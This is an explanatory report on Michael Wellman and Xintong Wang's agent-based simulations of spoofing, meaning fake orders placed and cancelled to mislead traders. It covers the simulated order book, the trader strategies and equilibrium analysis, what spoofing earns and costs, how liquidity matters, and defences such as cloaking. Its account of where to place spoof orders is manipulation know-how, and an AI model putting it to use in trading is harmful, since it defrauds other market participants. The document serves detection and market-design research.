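# Michael Wellman's agent-based studies of spoofing and market manipulation by trading algorithms

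## The simulated market and how spoofing misleads traders in it

Michael Wellman is a professor of computer science at the University of Michigan who studies how automated agents behave when their decisions affect one another. Since 2017 he has published a series of studies of spoofing, which means placing large orders to buy or sell a security while intending to cancel them before anyone fills them. These orders mislead other traders about demand or supply, and the spoofer profits from the price change that follows. His principal co-author is Xintong Wang, a former doctoral student of his who finished at Michigan in 2021 and now teaches computer science at Rutgers University.

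*AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) profiled the project for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had recommended a $200,000 grant for it. Algorithms already managed more than half of the trading volume in US equities, and Wellman worried that some of them would learn to manipulate markets. Outsiders could not tell how far trading firms had automated spoofing. He wanted to reproduce spoofing in the laboratory to "reliably detect it and design markets to reduce vulnerability". He first had to find out what kind of trader spoofing works on, and whether sensible traders would keep trading in the way that exposes them to it.

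The model first appeared in Wang and Wellman's conference paper *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). The fullest account is a 2021 journal article by Wang, Hoang and colleagues with the same main title. It extends and supersedes the 2017 paper and two later ones.

### The order book and a spoofing episode

Most exchanges let anyone submit an offer at any moment and match offers as they arrive. The usual kind of offer is a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If a compatible order is already waiting, the exchange executes the trade immediately at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order joins the order book, the list of unfilled limit orders. The highest buy price in the book is the best bid, and the lowest sell price is the best ask. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks.

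Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, a talk at the US brokerage regulator FINRA, showed a small order book before and after a spoof order of 200 shares:

| Price | Side | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101.12 | sell | 4 | 4 |
| 101.10 | sell | 15 | 15 |
| 101.04 | sell | 20 | 20 |
| 101.03 | sell (best ask) | 8 | 8 |
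| 101.01 | buy (best bid) | 3 | 3 |
| 101.00 | buy | 2 | 202 |
| 100.99 | buy | 11 | 11 |
| 100.98 | buy | 18 | 18 |

Before the spoof, there are sell orders for 47 shares and buy orders for 34. The spoof raises the buy orders to 234 shares, although nobody's desire to own the security has changed.

Suppose (the rest of the example is invented) that the manipulator bought some shares earlier at 101.01. Other traders see the large buy orders, expect the price to rise, and bid more. They buy up the shares on offer at 101.03 and 101.04, and the best bid climbs to 101.05. The manipulator sells at 101.05, cancels the buy orders for 200 shares, and makes four cents on each share sold. Wang and colleagues reproduce a real episode from a 2013 notice by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, in which a manipulator allegedly moved the price in both directions in 0.6 seconds. Large sell orders pushed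 the price down until the manipulator's real buy order filled. Large buy orders then replaced them and pushed the price up until its real sell order filled.

The spoof order sits one tick below the best bid, where other traders can easily see it. It is shielded from execution because an incoming seller trades first with the bid for three shares at 101.01.

### Why a simulation

Exchange records show orders and cancellations but not intent, and the US ban on spoofing depends on intent. Cancelling is ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the NASDAQ exchange in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders and the median order lasted less than a second. A few researchers have had better records, including one group that obtained complete order data by account from the Korea Exchange and found that spoofers there favoured volatile stocks with low market capitalisation. But Wang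 (2019) pointed out in *Studies on the Computational Modeling and Design of Financial Markets* that there are no large datasets of real orders with the manipulation labelled.

Even with spoof orders labeled, measuring their effect on the price would require knowing what the price would have been without them, and historical data only record what happened. The case of Navinder Singh Sarao shows the difficulty. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 over orders worth about $200 million, placed before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, which he allegedly replaced or modified 19,000 times before cancelling them. The US futures regulator held him responsible for significant imbalances in the order book, but later analysis has cast doubt on whether he caused the crash.

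Because their market is simulated, Wang and Wellman can run the same day twice and add a spoofer to only one run. Both runs have the same traders, who arrive at the same times with the same information and preferences, so any difference between the runs is due to the spoofer. But the traders are artificial, so the results depend a good deal on how they decide what to bid.

### Building the market

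The simulated market trades one security for 10,000 time steps. The security has a fundamental value, an underlying worth common to everybody, which starts at 100,000 and then drifts at random:

rₜ = max{0, κr̄ + (1 − κ)rₜ₋₁ + uₜ}

Here rₜ is the fundamental value at step t, r̄ is its long-run mean of 100,000, and κ (kappa), which Wang and colleagues set at 0.05, is the strength of the pull back to that mean. The term uₜ is a random shock from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each step therefore closes 5% of the gap between the current value and 100,000, then adds a new shock. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the value from going negative. Researchers have observed this kind of mean reversion in foreign exchange and commodity prices.

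No trader sees rₜ. On each visit to the market a background trader (a simulated investor with its own reasons to hold the security, as opposed to the manipulator) receives a noisy observation, equal to rₜ plus a random error of its own. It combines this with its earlier observations by Bayes' rule, giving less weight to the new one the noisier it is. What the trader needs, though, is the value at the end of the run, because that is when the simulator values its holdings. So it projects its estimate forward, allowing for the pull towards the mean:

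forecast of final value = (1 − (1 − κ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ) × r̄ + (1 − κ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ × current estimate

where T is the last step. With κ at 0.05, half of any gap closes in about 14 steps. It follows that the forecast stays very close to 100,000 until roughly the last hundred steps, and that a trader's private observations bear on its prices mainly near the close.

Without private values, the traders would have little reason to trade with one another. A trader may own up to 10 units or owe up to 10, and for each trader the simulator draws 20 numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 5 million (a standard deviation of about 2,236). It sorts them from highest to lowest and assigns them to successive units, so each further unit is worth less to the trader than the one before. The trader resembles an investor with a target holding, who is eager to buy when far below the target and reluctant once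 past it. A buyer values the next unit at its forecast of the final fundamental value plus its private value for that unit.

A trader's surplus is its cash from trading plus the final value of its holdings, including private values. When one background trader sells a unit to another, the price and the fundamental value cancel out of their combined surplus, leaving the buyer's private value for the unit minus the seller's. The total surplus of all background traders therefore measures how well the market moves units to those who most want them. A false price does damage when it prevents or misdirects such trades.

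Background traders arrive at random, each on average once every 200 steps, or about 50 times in a run. On arrival, a trader withdraws any unfilled order, is assigned to buy or sell with equal probability, and submits a limit order for a single unit. The fundamental value keeps changing while the order waits. If the value rises, an old sell order becomes a bargain for the next buyer, a risk to the seller that economists call adverse selection.

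### Traders who ignore the book and traders who learn from it

Wang and colleagues let background traders set their prices in either of two ways.

A zero intelligence (ZI) trader, introduced by Gode and Sunder in 1993, sets its price by drawing a random profit to request relative to its own valuation. If it values a unit at 100,050 and its requested profit ranges from 0 to 500, it bids between 99,550 and 100,050, with every price equally likely. Some versions also have a threshold, the fraction of the requested profit they will accept to trade immediately. If the trader has drawn a requested profit of 300, it would bid 99,750, but with a threshold of 0.8 it will accept any waiting sell order that gives it at least 240, which means a price of 99,810 or less. A ZI trader can therefore respond to the best prices on offer, but it infers nothing from the rest of the order book, so a spoof order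 behind the best bid does not change its pricing rule.

A heuristic belief learning (HBL) trader, which descends from a strategy by Gjerstad and Dickhaut, tries to work out from recent orders how likely each price is to be accepted. It remembers the orders submitted during the last few trades. For a buyer considering a bid at price P, the estimated chance of success is

f(P) = (TBL + AL) / (TBL + AL + RBG)

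- TBL is the number of transacted bids at P or less. If a lower bid found a seller, a bid at P should too.
- AL is the number of asks, that is sell orders, at P or less. Those sellers were willing to take P.
- RBG is the number of rejected bids at P or more. If a higher bid failed, a bid at P would probably have failed as well.

The trader computes f at the prices it has encountered and fills in the prices between them with a smooth curve. It then picks the price that maximises its gain if filled multiplied by the chance of being filled. For sellers the formula is the mirror image. (Early in a run, before enough trades have happened, an HBL trader behaves like a ZI trader.)

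An order still in the book may be filled later, so Wang and colleagues define when it counts as rejected. They allow each order a grace period of 200 steps, the average time between a trader's visits. An order that has stood longer than that without trading counts as one full rejection. One that has stood for less time counts as a fraction, so an order cancelled after 50 steps is a quarter of a rejection.

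A small hypothetical example shows how a spoof order changes this calculation. A buyer values a unit at 100,050 and is choosing between a low bid of 99,990 and a high bid of 100,000. Its memory contains 6 favourable orders at either price, 2 rejected bids that count against the low price, and 1 that counts against the high price. A spoofer then places a buy order for 200 units at 99,995 and leaves it standing long enough for all 200 units to count as rejected bids.

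| Bid | Gain if filled | Chance before spoof | Expected gain before | Chance after spoof | Expected gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 60 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 45 | 6/208 = 0.029 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 6/7 = 0.857 | 43 | 6/7 = 0.857 | 43 |

Before the spoof, the buyer bids 99,990. Afterwards that bid seems to have almost no chance of being accepted, because 200 units of higher bids appear to have gone unfilled. The spoof order is priced below 100,000, so it does not count against a bid at 100,000, and the buyer now offers that much, ten more for the same unit. The buyer values the unit the same as before, but it now expects to have to pay more to get a seller.

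The spoof order does not have to stand for the full 200 steps either. With 28 background traders, one arrives about every seven steps. If the spoofer cancels after seven steps, its 200 units count as seven rejections, enough to cut the low bid's expected gain from 45 to 24. The example is closely balanced, and a buyer who preferred one price more strongly would be harder to sway.

### The basic spoofer

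In the basic model, the manipulator places a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid at step 1,000. Until the end of the run, whenever the best bid changes, it cancels that order and places a new one, again one tick below. Without the spoofer, each side of the book holds an average of 12 orders in the thin market, which has 28 background traders, and 30 in the thick market, which has 65. The spoof order is therefore about 17 times the usual depth of one side in the thin market and nearly 7 times in the thick one.

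This basic version only pushes the price up. To profit, the spoofer must also buy before the rise and sell after it. Wang and Wellman add those steps when they measure the spoofer's profits.

The model assumes conditions under which the spoof orders never fill. Background traders sell one unit at a time, so an arriving seller always meets the better bid in front of the spoof order. If that bid fills, the spoofer, which in effect reacts infinitely fast, replaces its own order before anybody else arrives. Real spoofers are fast too, but they run some risk that a large sell order will sweep through the best bid and into theirs, leaving them with 200 unwanted units. The model leaves this risk out, which makes spoofing safer than it would be on an exchange.

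### Which strategies would traders choose?

A modeller could make the market as vulnerable to spoofing as he liked by filling it with HBL traders, or immune by filling it with ZI traders. Neither result would mean much, because spoofing matters only if traders with a free choice would read the order book and would keep reading it once a spoofer was present. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, make the general point that agent-based simulation is in a sense too flexible, since a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing how the agents behave. The outcomes of interest are those that follow when the agents choose rationally.

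Wang and colleagues use empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA), which estimates the payoffs of a game by simulation and then looks for an equilibrium. In the spoofing studies, each background trader chooses from eleven strategies. Seven are ZI strategies, which differ in the profit they request and in the threshold for settling early, and four are HBL strategies with memories of 2, 3, 5 or 8 trades. The researchers assign strategies to the traders, run the market thousands of times, and record the average surplus each strategy earns. An equilibrium is a mix of strategies from which no trader can gain by switching alone to another strategy in the set. The largest gain any trader could make by switching is the mix's regret, which is zero in an exact equilibrium.

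The search begins with markets in which every trader uses the same strategy and checks whether a single trader would do better by switching to another. If so, the search adds that other strategy to the set under study and continues. It stops once every candidate has either failed or held up against every deviation, and at least one has held up.

Even counting only how many traders use each strategy, 28 traders and eleven strategies allow about 473 million combinations, too many to simulate. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the market of 28 by a game of four players, which has 1,001 combinations, and the market of 65 by a game of five. To find what a strategy earns in the four-player game, they simulate the full market with one trader using that strategy and the other 27 split into three blocks of nine, with each block using the strategy of one of the other players. This preserves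 the effect of a single trader switching strategy. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but they cite tests on financial market games with up to 216 agents in which the extra regret was small compared with the ordinary variability of the simulations.

The traders face nine market environments, which combine three levels of shock to the fundamental value with three levels of noise in the observations. The shock variances are 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million, and the noise variances are 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion. In a low-shock market, a trader returning after 200 steps gives the new observation almost all the weight in its estimate of the current value if noise is low, about half if noise is medium, and about a thousandth if noise is high. Large shocks make past prices a poorer guide to future ones, and heavy noise leaves traders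 with little information of their own. The environments therefore differ in how much traders can learn from the order book and how much they need to. The nine environments, two market sizes, and the presence or absence of a spoofer make 36 games.

The equilibria are provisional, partly because the payoffs have sampling error, the small games only approximate the large ones, and the search may miss equilibria that mix many strategies. The spoofer also follows a fixed routine and does not adapt to the other traders. Wang and Wellman considered the short list of strategies the most important limitation. They tried ZI traders that request larger profits and HBL traders with longer memories, and none of these appeared in equilibrium. But the eleven strategies are a tiny sample of the ways to trade, and if another strategy earned more against one of the reported mixes, that mix would not be an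 equilibrium.

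## What spoofing earns and what it costs the market

Without a spoofer, traders in the simulated market usually choose to learn from the order book. In 16 of the 18 markets (nine environments in two sizes), Wang and colleagues found an equilibrium in which some or all traders use heuristic belief learning (HBL). The two exceptions are markets of 28 traders with large shocks to the fundamental value and low or medium noise. In those two, past orders are scarce and soon out of date, while traders' own observations are fairly good, so every trader chooses a zero intelligence (ZI) strategy.

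To measure the benefit of this learning, Wang and colleagues removed the HBL strategies and searched for equilibria again. With 28 traders, small shocks and low noise, total surplus was 16,929 without HBL and about 18,200 with it. A perfect allocation of units would have yielded 18,389 on average, so learning raised the market from 92% to 99% of the possible gains. Surplus is lower in the ZI equilibrium because all its traders request a profit of at least 250 per unit. Even though most of them will accept 80% of that, a buyer and a seller with less than 450 to gain between them never trade. HBL also generally improved price discovery by keeping transaction prices closer to the estimated fundamental value.

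In markets with 65 traders, high noise, and either small or large shocks, surplus was slightly lower when traders could learn using HBL (42,981 against 43,197 without it in the large-shock case). Each trader in those markets still does better by learning, given what the others do.

### Adding a spoofer

Wang and colleagues then simulated 20,000 pairs of runs, one with a spoofer and one without, for each equilibrium that included HBL traders. The spoofer raised prices in every market, and more with 28 traders than with 65, but the average rise was at most about 40 on a price of around 100,000.

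They attribute the difference to a thin market gathering less information about prices, which makes it easier to mislead. The same 200 units also make up more of a thin order book. In *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020), Mizuta used a separate simulated market and found that a spoofer can profit by showing more spoof orders than there are orders waiting in the book. Wang's spoofer easily exceeds that threshold in both market sizes.

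How long the rise lasts depends on who else is trading. Where HBL traders outnumber ZI traders, the gap tends to widen during the run because HBL traders treat one another's higher bids as confirmation. Where ZI traders are the majority, their unchanged pricing pulls the market back. The effect also fades with time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to mean reversion and to traders' accumulated observations. But those observations begin to affect forecasts only in the last hundred steps or so, so any earlier fading must have another cause, perhaps the steadying influence of the ZI traders.

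Spoofing reduced the HBL traders' combined surplus by an average of 184 per run in the thin markets and 238 in the thick ones. ZI traders as a group gained 19 and 40, because some of them sold to HBL traders whom the spoofing had led to bid too much. The net loss was therefore about 165 in the thin markets, or 0.9% of a total surplus of roughly 18,000, and about 198 in the thick ones, or 0.5% of roughly 43,000.

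The spoofer gained nothing from this loss, since it never traded in these runs. The loss came from trades that didn't happen or that gave units to traders who valued them less. Prices also became less informative. In the 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues reported that transaction prices strayed significantly further from the estimated fundamental value when a spoofer was present.

### The spoofer's profit

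To measure profits, Wang and colleagues gave the manipulator a simple trading routine. This agent, the exploiter, buys one unit when somebody offers it for less than 100,000, waits 1,000 steps, and sells when somebody bids more than 100,000. In half of the paired runs it also places spoof orders while it waits.

The routine makes money even without spoofing, since the fundamental value keeps returning to 100,000 and traders with strong private reasons to buy or sell keep arriving. In thin markets, with 28 traders, the exploiter earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it, a gain of about 2%. In thick markets, with 65 traders, it earned 46.3 without spoofing and 50.5 with it, a gain of about 9%. The gain was statistically significant in every setting but ranged only from 1.2 to 11.5, partly because the exploiter has a single unit to sell at the raised price. In later experiments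 with 64 traders, where the exploiter could trade many units, spoofing added between about 40 and 60.

The traders' losses and the spoofer's gain of 4 come from different experiments, so their forty-to-one ratio does not measure how much spoofing destroys relative to what it earns. The losses follow 9,000 steps of continuous spoofing by an agent that never trades, whereas the gain comes from an agent that waits 1,000 steps and trades one unit.

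### When traders can change strategy

Both experiments hold the background traders' strategies fixed. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for equilibria again with the spoofer present, to see whether traders would stop using information from the order book.

Spoofing usually reduced HBL's share, but HBL still appeared in at least one equilibrium in 14 of the 18 markets, down from 16, so most of the markets remained vulnerable to spoofing. In one thin market with large shocks and high noise, its share rose from 87% to 97%. HBL traders lose something to the spoofer, but in most environments they would lose more by ignoring the order book.

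The table gives the share of HBL traders and the total surplus in some of these markets. A slash separates values from different equilibria of the same market.

| Market | HBL share, no spoofer | Surplus, no spoofer | HBL share, spoofer | Surplus, spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 traders, low shock, medium noise | 83% / 79% | 43,249 / 43,086 | 80% | 42,961 |
| 65 traders, high shock, low noise | 37% | 42,455 | 29% / 0% | 41,815 / 39,502 |
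| 65 traders, high shock, medium noise | 37% / 32% | 42,383 / 42,144 | 0% | 40,091 |
| 65 traders, low shock, high noise | 94% | 42,946 | 80% / 74% | 43,061 / 43,103 |
| 65 traders, high shock, high noise | 89% | 42,981 | 71% | 43,143 |
| 28 traders, medium shock, low noise | 58% / 0% | 17,947 / 16,693 | 0% | 16,774 |

Surplus usually falls by 1% or less if some traders still use HBL, and the large falls occur when none do. With 65 traders, high shocks and medium noise, surplus drops by about 5%. With low noise, surplus in one of the two equilibria is 7% lower than in the market without a spoofer. ZI traders ignore spoof orders, so this loss comes entirely from the change in strategies. All the traders in these two equilibria request at least 250 per unit, which also wasted many trades when HBL was unavailable.

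These large falls are also the least certain results. With high shocks and low noise, the market could settle at 29% HBL and lose 1.5%, or at no HBL and lose 7%, and the model does not determine which. The medium-noise market may also have a milder outcome that the search missed. The market in the last row of the table has a poor equilibrium without HBL even when there is no spoofer.

In thick markets with high noise and either low or high shocks, surplus is slightly higher with the spoofer than without. The confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no real gain. A gain would make sense, though, because in these two markets traders did better collectively when nobody could use HBL, and some traders stop using HBL when the spoofer is present. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a paper on governing AI in finance, summarizes the simulation studies as showing that spoofing makes markets less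 efficient. That is true of most of Wang's markets, but the results for these two don't support it.

### Spoofing in liquid and illiquid markets

A market is liquid when people can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Comparing 28 traders with 65 is a crude test of whether liquidity protects against spoofing, because the number of traders changes along with the liquidity. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues, including Wellman, kept the traders the same and varied liquidity directly. The Wang here is Yongzhao Wang of the University of Liverpool.

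Gu and colleagues simulated a market with 12 ZI traders, 12 HBL traders, a spoofer and a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell. The market maker returns about every 29 steps and posts a ladder of one-unit orders on each side of its forecast of the final value. The researchers combined three gaps between its best buy and sell prices (16, 64 and 256 ticks) with three distances between rungs (10, 50 and 100 ticks), making nine settings. In the most liquid setting, the ladder starts 8 ticks from the forecast and has closely spaced rungs. In the least liquid, it starts 128 ticks away and the rungs are 100 ticks apart.

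The spoofer arrives about every 50 steps. Each time, it places a buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid, and a real order to sell one unit. It owns nothing at the start, so it sells units it will owe at the end of the run, and it profits if it sells them for more than the final fundamental value. Three versions of the spoofer differ only in the price of the sell order:

- The baseline spoofer asks one tick more than its forecast of the final value.
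- The tuned spoofer adds a fixed markup, which Gu and colleagues chose for each setting by trying values up to 200 and keeping the most profitable.
- The third spoofer uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an algorithm by trial and error to maximise a reward. Over 2,500 simulated runs it learned to vary its markup with market conditions such as the best prices, recent volatility and the time remaining.

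Gu and colleagues programmed the RL spoofer to place the spoof order, so it learned only what price to charge.

All three spoofers made money in all nine settings, averaged over 40,000 runs each. The tuned and RL spoofers earned far more than the baseline in illiquid markets, but they earned less and did less harm as liquidity rose. In the least liquid setting, the midprice (halfway between the best bid and the best ask) climbed after the spoofer arrived and HBL traders lost substantially, while in the most liquid setting the midprice hardly rose. ZI traders gained from every spoofer in every setting.

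The baseline spoofer left HBL traders better off in most settings. It sold at such low prices that they gained more from its real orders than they lost from its false ones, and the midprice fell instead of rising. The traders' benefit largely disappeared in the least liquid markets.

Gu and colleagues argue that liquidity helps partly because the market maker's orders correct HBL traders' beliefs. If the forecast is 100,000, the market maker in the most liquid setting offers to sell at 100,008, and an HBL buyer counts each such offer as evidence that a bid of 100,008 or more will succeed. A spoof order may make low bids look hopeless, but the buyer has no reason to bid much above 100,008. In the least liquid setting, the market maker's lowest offer is 100,128, so bids can rise much further before reaching it. HBL sellers also learn from unsold offers to ask for less, which pushes the price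 down.

The market maker also competes with the spoofer for customers. If a misled buyer bids 100,100 in the most liquid setting, the market maker's cheaper offers fill first. The spoofer has to cut its price to sell anything, and the cheaper sell order then works against the price rise the spoofer is trying to create. Both explanations follow from the trading rules, but Gu and colleagues do not measure how much each contributes.

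The best markups for the tuned spoofer show how its method changes with liquidity:

| Market maker's price gap | Rungs 10 apart | Rungs 50 apart | Rungs 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 | 100 | 110 | 140 |

In the three most liquid settings, with markups of 10 or 40, the spoofer sells more units at a small profit on each. In the other settings it sells fewer units at a larger profit on each. Gu and colleagues call these two regimes and suggest that spoofers switch between them at some critical level of liquidity. Their evidence is a gap of about 1.5 units in the number sold. But the markups rise fairly steadily, and nine settings are too few to show whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

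Speed matters most in liquid markets, where the spoofer's profit comes from many small sales. Arriving every 50 steps instead of every 167 raised the tuned spoofer's profit by 34.5% in the most liquid setting and 12.6% in the least liquid. A slow spoofer also has more of its spoof orders filled, although sellers still arrive with only one unit at a time. Wang's infinitely fast spoofer never risked having its spoof orders filled.

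The study has two larger gaps. Its background traders cannot change strategy, though in Wang's experiments the biggest losses came from traders giving up HBL. Gu and colleagues also did not simulate the spoofer with its sell orders but without its spoof orders. A patient seller who asks 140 above the forecast can probably find an eager buyer now and then in an illiquid market without deceiving anybody. Wang's exploiter made most of its money that way, so some of the profit that Gu and colleagues report is probably ordinary trading profit, which may also account for some of the difference in profit between liquid and illiquid markets. The midprice is better evidence than profit that spoof orders themselves have less effect in liquid markets, although the spoofer's lower sell prices there also hold the midprice down.

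### Other models and real markets

Gu and colleagues contrast their result with *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015). They cite the 2016 version as finding that liquidity favours spoofing because trades happen faster. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because the 2015 model has no order book and no other traders. A single trader in a rising market moves around a small grid, where each square stands for a different holding of two contracts, and tries to reach the most profitable square. An obstacle on the grid represents a contract that is hard to buy because liquidity is poor, and spoofing moves the obstacle out of the way. When spoofing costs no more than honest trading, it is an optimal move in most squares, and from one square it shortens the route from four steps to two.

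In this model, then, the trader spoofs because liquidity is poor, much as in the simulations. Liquidity can still help a spoofer by letting its real orders fill sooner. But Martínez-Miranda and colleagues assume that spoofing works and do not derive it from the behaviour of other traders, so their model is weak evidence about which kind of market is easier to mislead.

Records from real exchanges are more informative about which stocks spoofers target. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) found that spoofers on the Korea Exchange made substantial extra profits. Their targets tended to be small, volatile stocks with low share prices and less transparent management. The targets' small size fits the simulations, because small companies' shares are often illiquid, but market capitalisation is only a rough measure of liquidity. Lee and colleagues also found that about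 half of the spoof orders accompanied day trading, so it is hard to tell from the records alone how much of the profit came from the deception and how much from the trading around it.

*Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors* (2019) reports that both institutions and individuals spoofed in Taiwan's index futures market, that spoofing was profitable, and that it was more common when volume and volatility were high. The volatility result fits the Korean pattern, but the volume result is harder to explain. High volume usually indicates liquidity, and a simple reading of Gu's results suggests that spoofers should avoid it. They may accept a smaller effect on the price in return for getting their real orders filled quickly, or the order book may be thin at such times despite the heavy trading. The study also found that volume, volatility and the gap between the best bid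 and ask all rose after spoof orders, so some of the damage falls on traders whom the spoofer never deals with.

The simulations don't establish how much spoofing earns in practice, and their figures are more useful for comparing one market with another. Gu and colleagues put Navinder Singh Sarao's profit at $40 million, but this isn't directly comparable to a simulated gain of 4 ticks on one unit because Sarao traded on a far larger scale. His profit may also be atypical, since prosecutors are more likely to pursue a trader who has made a fortune.

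## Reducing spoofing through market rules, trading strategies and detection

Because most of the simulated markets remained vulnerable even after traders had adapted, Wang and Wellman looked for ways to make spoofing less profitable. They tried changing what the exchange shows traders, and then how traders learn from what they see. Other researchers have studied how exchanges match orders and whether they should charge for cancellations.

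### Hiding the best prices

A spoofer wants its order just behind the best bid, which is easy to arrange when everybody can see the best bid. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, proposed that the exchange hide it. Under their rule, called cloaking, the exchange hides the best K price levels on each side of the order book and shows the rest. It still matches orders against the full book, and it reports every trade at once. Applied to the small order book from Wang's talk, the rule gives traders these views:

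| Price | Side | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101.12 | sell | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 101.10 | sell | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 101.04 | sell | 20 | 20 | hidden |
| 101.03 | sell | 8 | hidden | hidden |
| 101.01 | buy | 3 | hidden | hidden |
| 101.00 | buy | 2 | 2 | hidden |
| 100.99 | buy | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100.98 | buy | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The spoofer now places its order one tick below the best bid it can see, which puts the order at 101.00 with the full book, 100.99 when K is 1 and 100.98 when K is 2. The lower price weakens the spoof because the order discourages heuristic belief learning (HBL) traders from bidding at its own price or below, but not at higher prices. A spoof order at 100.98 leaves bids of 100.99 and 101.00 looking as good as before, so buyers have less reason to raise their offers.

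Cloaking should also make spoofing riskier, since the spoofer can no longer see how many orders an incoming seller would fill before reaching its own. But the simulated spoofer still reacts instantly and never has a spoof order filled, so the experiments leave out this second deterrent.

Hiding orders also makes it harder for honest traders to learn from the market. HBL traders miss a competitive order if its owner cancels it while it is hidden. If better orders arrive in front of it, HBL traders eventually see it, but by then it may be out of date. Zero intelligence (ZI) traders have a smaller problem, which is that they can't see the best price when deciding whether to trade immediately. Wang and colleagues gave them three extra strategies in which they accept 40% of the requested profit.

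The test used 64 background traders and one exploiter, with K set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. It covered three of the nine environments: low shocks with high noise, medium shocks with medium noise, and high shocks with low noise. The exploiter could now buy and sell several units, and it chose whether to spoof.

Even without spoofing, hiding order book levels reduced the background traders' surplus. In the low-shock market, surplus fell from about 42,200 with the full book visible to about 41,900 with one or two levels hidden. In the high-shock market, hiding four levels eliminated the use of HBL and reduced surplus by about 5%.

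The next table gives the background traders' surplus when the exploiter could spoof. Ranges and values separated by slashes show results from different equilibria of the same market.

| Market | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shocks, high noise | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,894 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,823 | 41,769 / 38,917 |
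| High shocks, low noise | 41,710 | 41,593 / 41,192 | 41,211 | 39,680 |

When the full order book was visible, the exploiter always spoofed. Hiding one level stopped it in the low-shock market and in three of the four equilibria of the medium-shock market; in the fourth, it still spoofed 71% of the time. Traders in both markets did better with one or two levels hidden than with none. In the high-shock market, every amount of cloaking left traders worse off, even in the equilibrium where hiding one level stopped spoofing. Spoofing had done little damage there, so the harm from cloaking outweighed the benefit of reducing spoofing.

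The gains are small, at most about 0.7% of surplus, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit is a transfer from the exploiter. In the low-shock market, hiding one level raised the background traders' surplus by 155, but the total including the exploiter's profit rose by only about 9. There is still good reason to adopt the rule if the aim is to protect ordinary investors, but it does little for the efficiency of the market as a whole.

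An exchange would also have to choose a fixed K without knowing how volatile the market would be, and a value that helps on a quiet day could do harm on a volatile one. Wang and colleagues kept K constant during each run because traders would find it hard to check that an exchange was applying a randomly varying rule honestly.

A determined spoofer might try to discover the hidden prices by probing. Wang and colleagues tested this and judged that the effort and risk exceed the gains, although some persistent probing in their tests earned more than the exploiter's equilibrium profit. Probing also exposes the spoofer to unwanted trades and attention from regulators. Cloaking therefore makes spoofing harder but does not rule it out.

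### Traders who learn more carefully

Traders can protect themselves without a change to the exchange's rules. The spoof order always sits one tick behind the best bid, which puts it at the second price level in the book. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a version of HBL that ignores all orders at one chosen level on both sides of the book.

They first measured what this costs when nobody spoofs, again with 64 background traders and one exploiter. The figures are the average payoff of an HBL trader:

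| Market | Uses whole book | Ignores best quotes | Ignores second level | Ignores third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shocks, high noise | 658 | 650 | 658 | 658 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 655 | 645 | 655 | 655 |
| High shocks, low noise | 649 | 641 | 649 | 649 |

Most of the useful information is in the best bid and ask. Traders who ignored these lost between 8 and 10, while those who ignored the second or third level lost almost nothing.

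In a second set of runs, the background traders used the whole book and the exploiter placed its spoof orders behind different bids:

| Market | Exploiter's profit without spoofing | Spoofing behind best bid | Behind second-best bid | Behind third-best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shocks, high noise | 483 | 525 | 494 | 488 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 295 | 356 | 312 | 299 |
| High shocks, low noise | 253 | 295 | 264 | 268 |

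Spoofing behind the best bid raised the exploiter's profit by 42, 61 and 42, or between 9% and 21%. Moving the spoof orders back one level cut that gain by roughly three quarters.

The best position for a spoofer is therefore the one that traders can ignore with the least loss. When HBL traders ignored the second level, their payoffs rose significantly, the exploiter's profit fell, and the price distortion in the medium-shock market almost vanished.

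Wang and colleagues then added the new strategies to the equilibrium analysis and concluded that spoofing no longer significantly reduced surplus. The results in their appendix are more mixed, with four equilibria in the low-shock market when a spoofer is present. In two, every trader ignores the second level, and surplus is about 41,740 or 42,120, as high as in comparable markets without spoofing. In the other two, every trader uses standard HBL, and surplus is 300 to 400 lower. A trader in either of these HBL equilibria gains nothing by being the only one to ignore the second level, although all traders would gain if they all did so. One possible reason is that misled buyers outbid a buyer who isn't misled.

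The appendix lists alternative strategies only for background traders, so the spoofer could not respond in the equilibrium games by moving its orders to a different price level. It did so only in separate runs against traders who used the whole order book. Those runs suggest that a spoofer who moved its orders back one level to escape the new strategy would still gain about 11 to 17, instead of 42 to 61.

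The second change to HBL adjusts the price it calculates, without changing how it learns. Standard HBL picks the best price for the current order as if the trader would never get another chance to trade. In the simulation traders return about 50 times, so finishing one trade quickly and moving on to the next has some value. Wang and colleagues had buyers bid a random amount more than their calculated price, and sellers ask a random amount less. The maximum adjustment ranged from 10 to 80 ticks, depending on the strategy.

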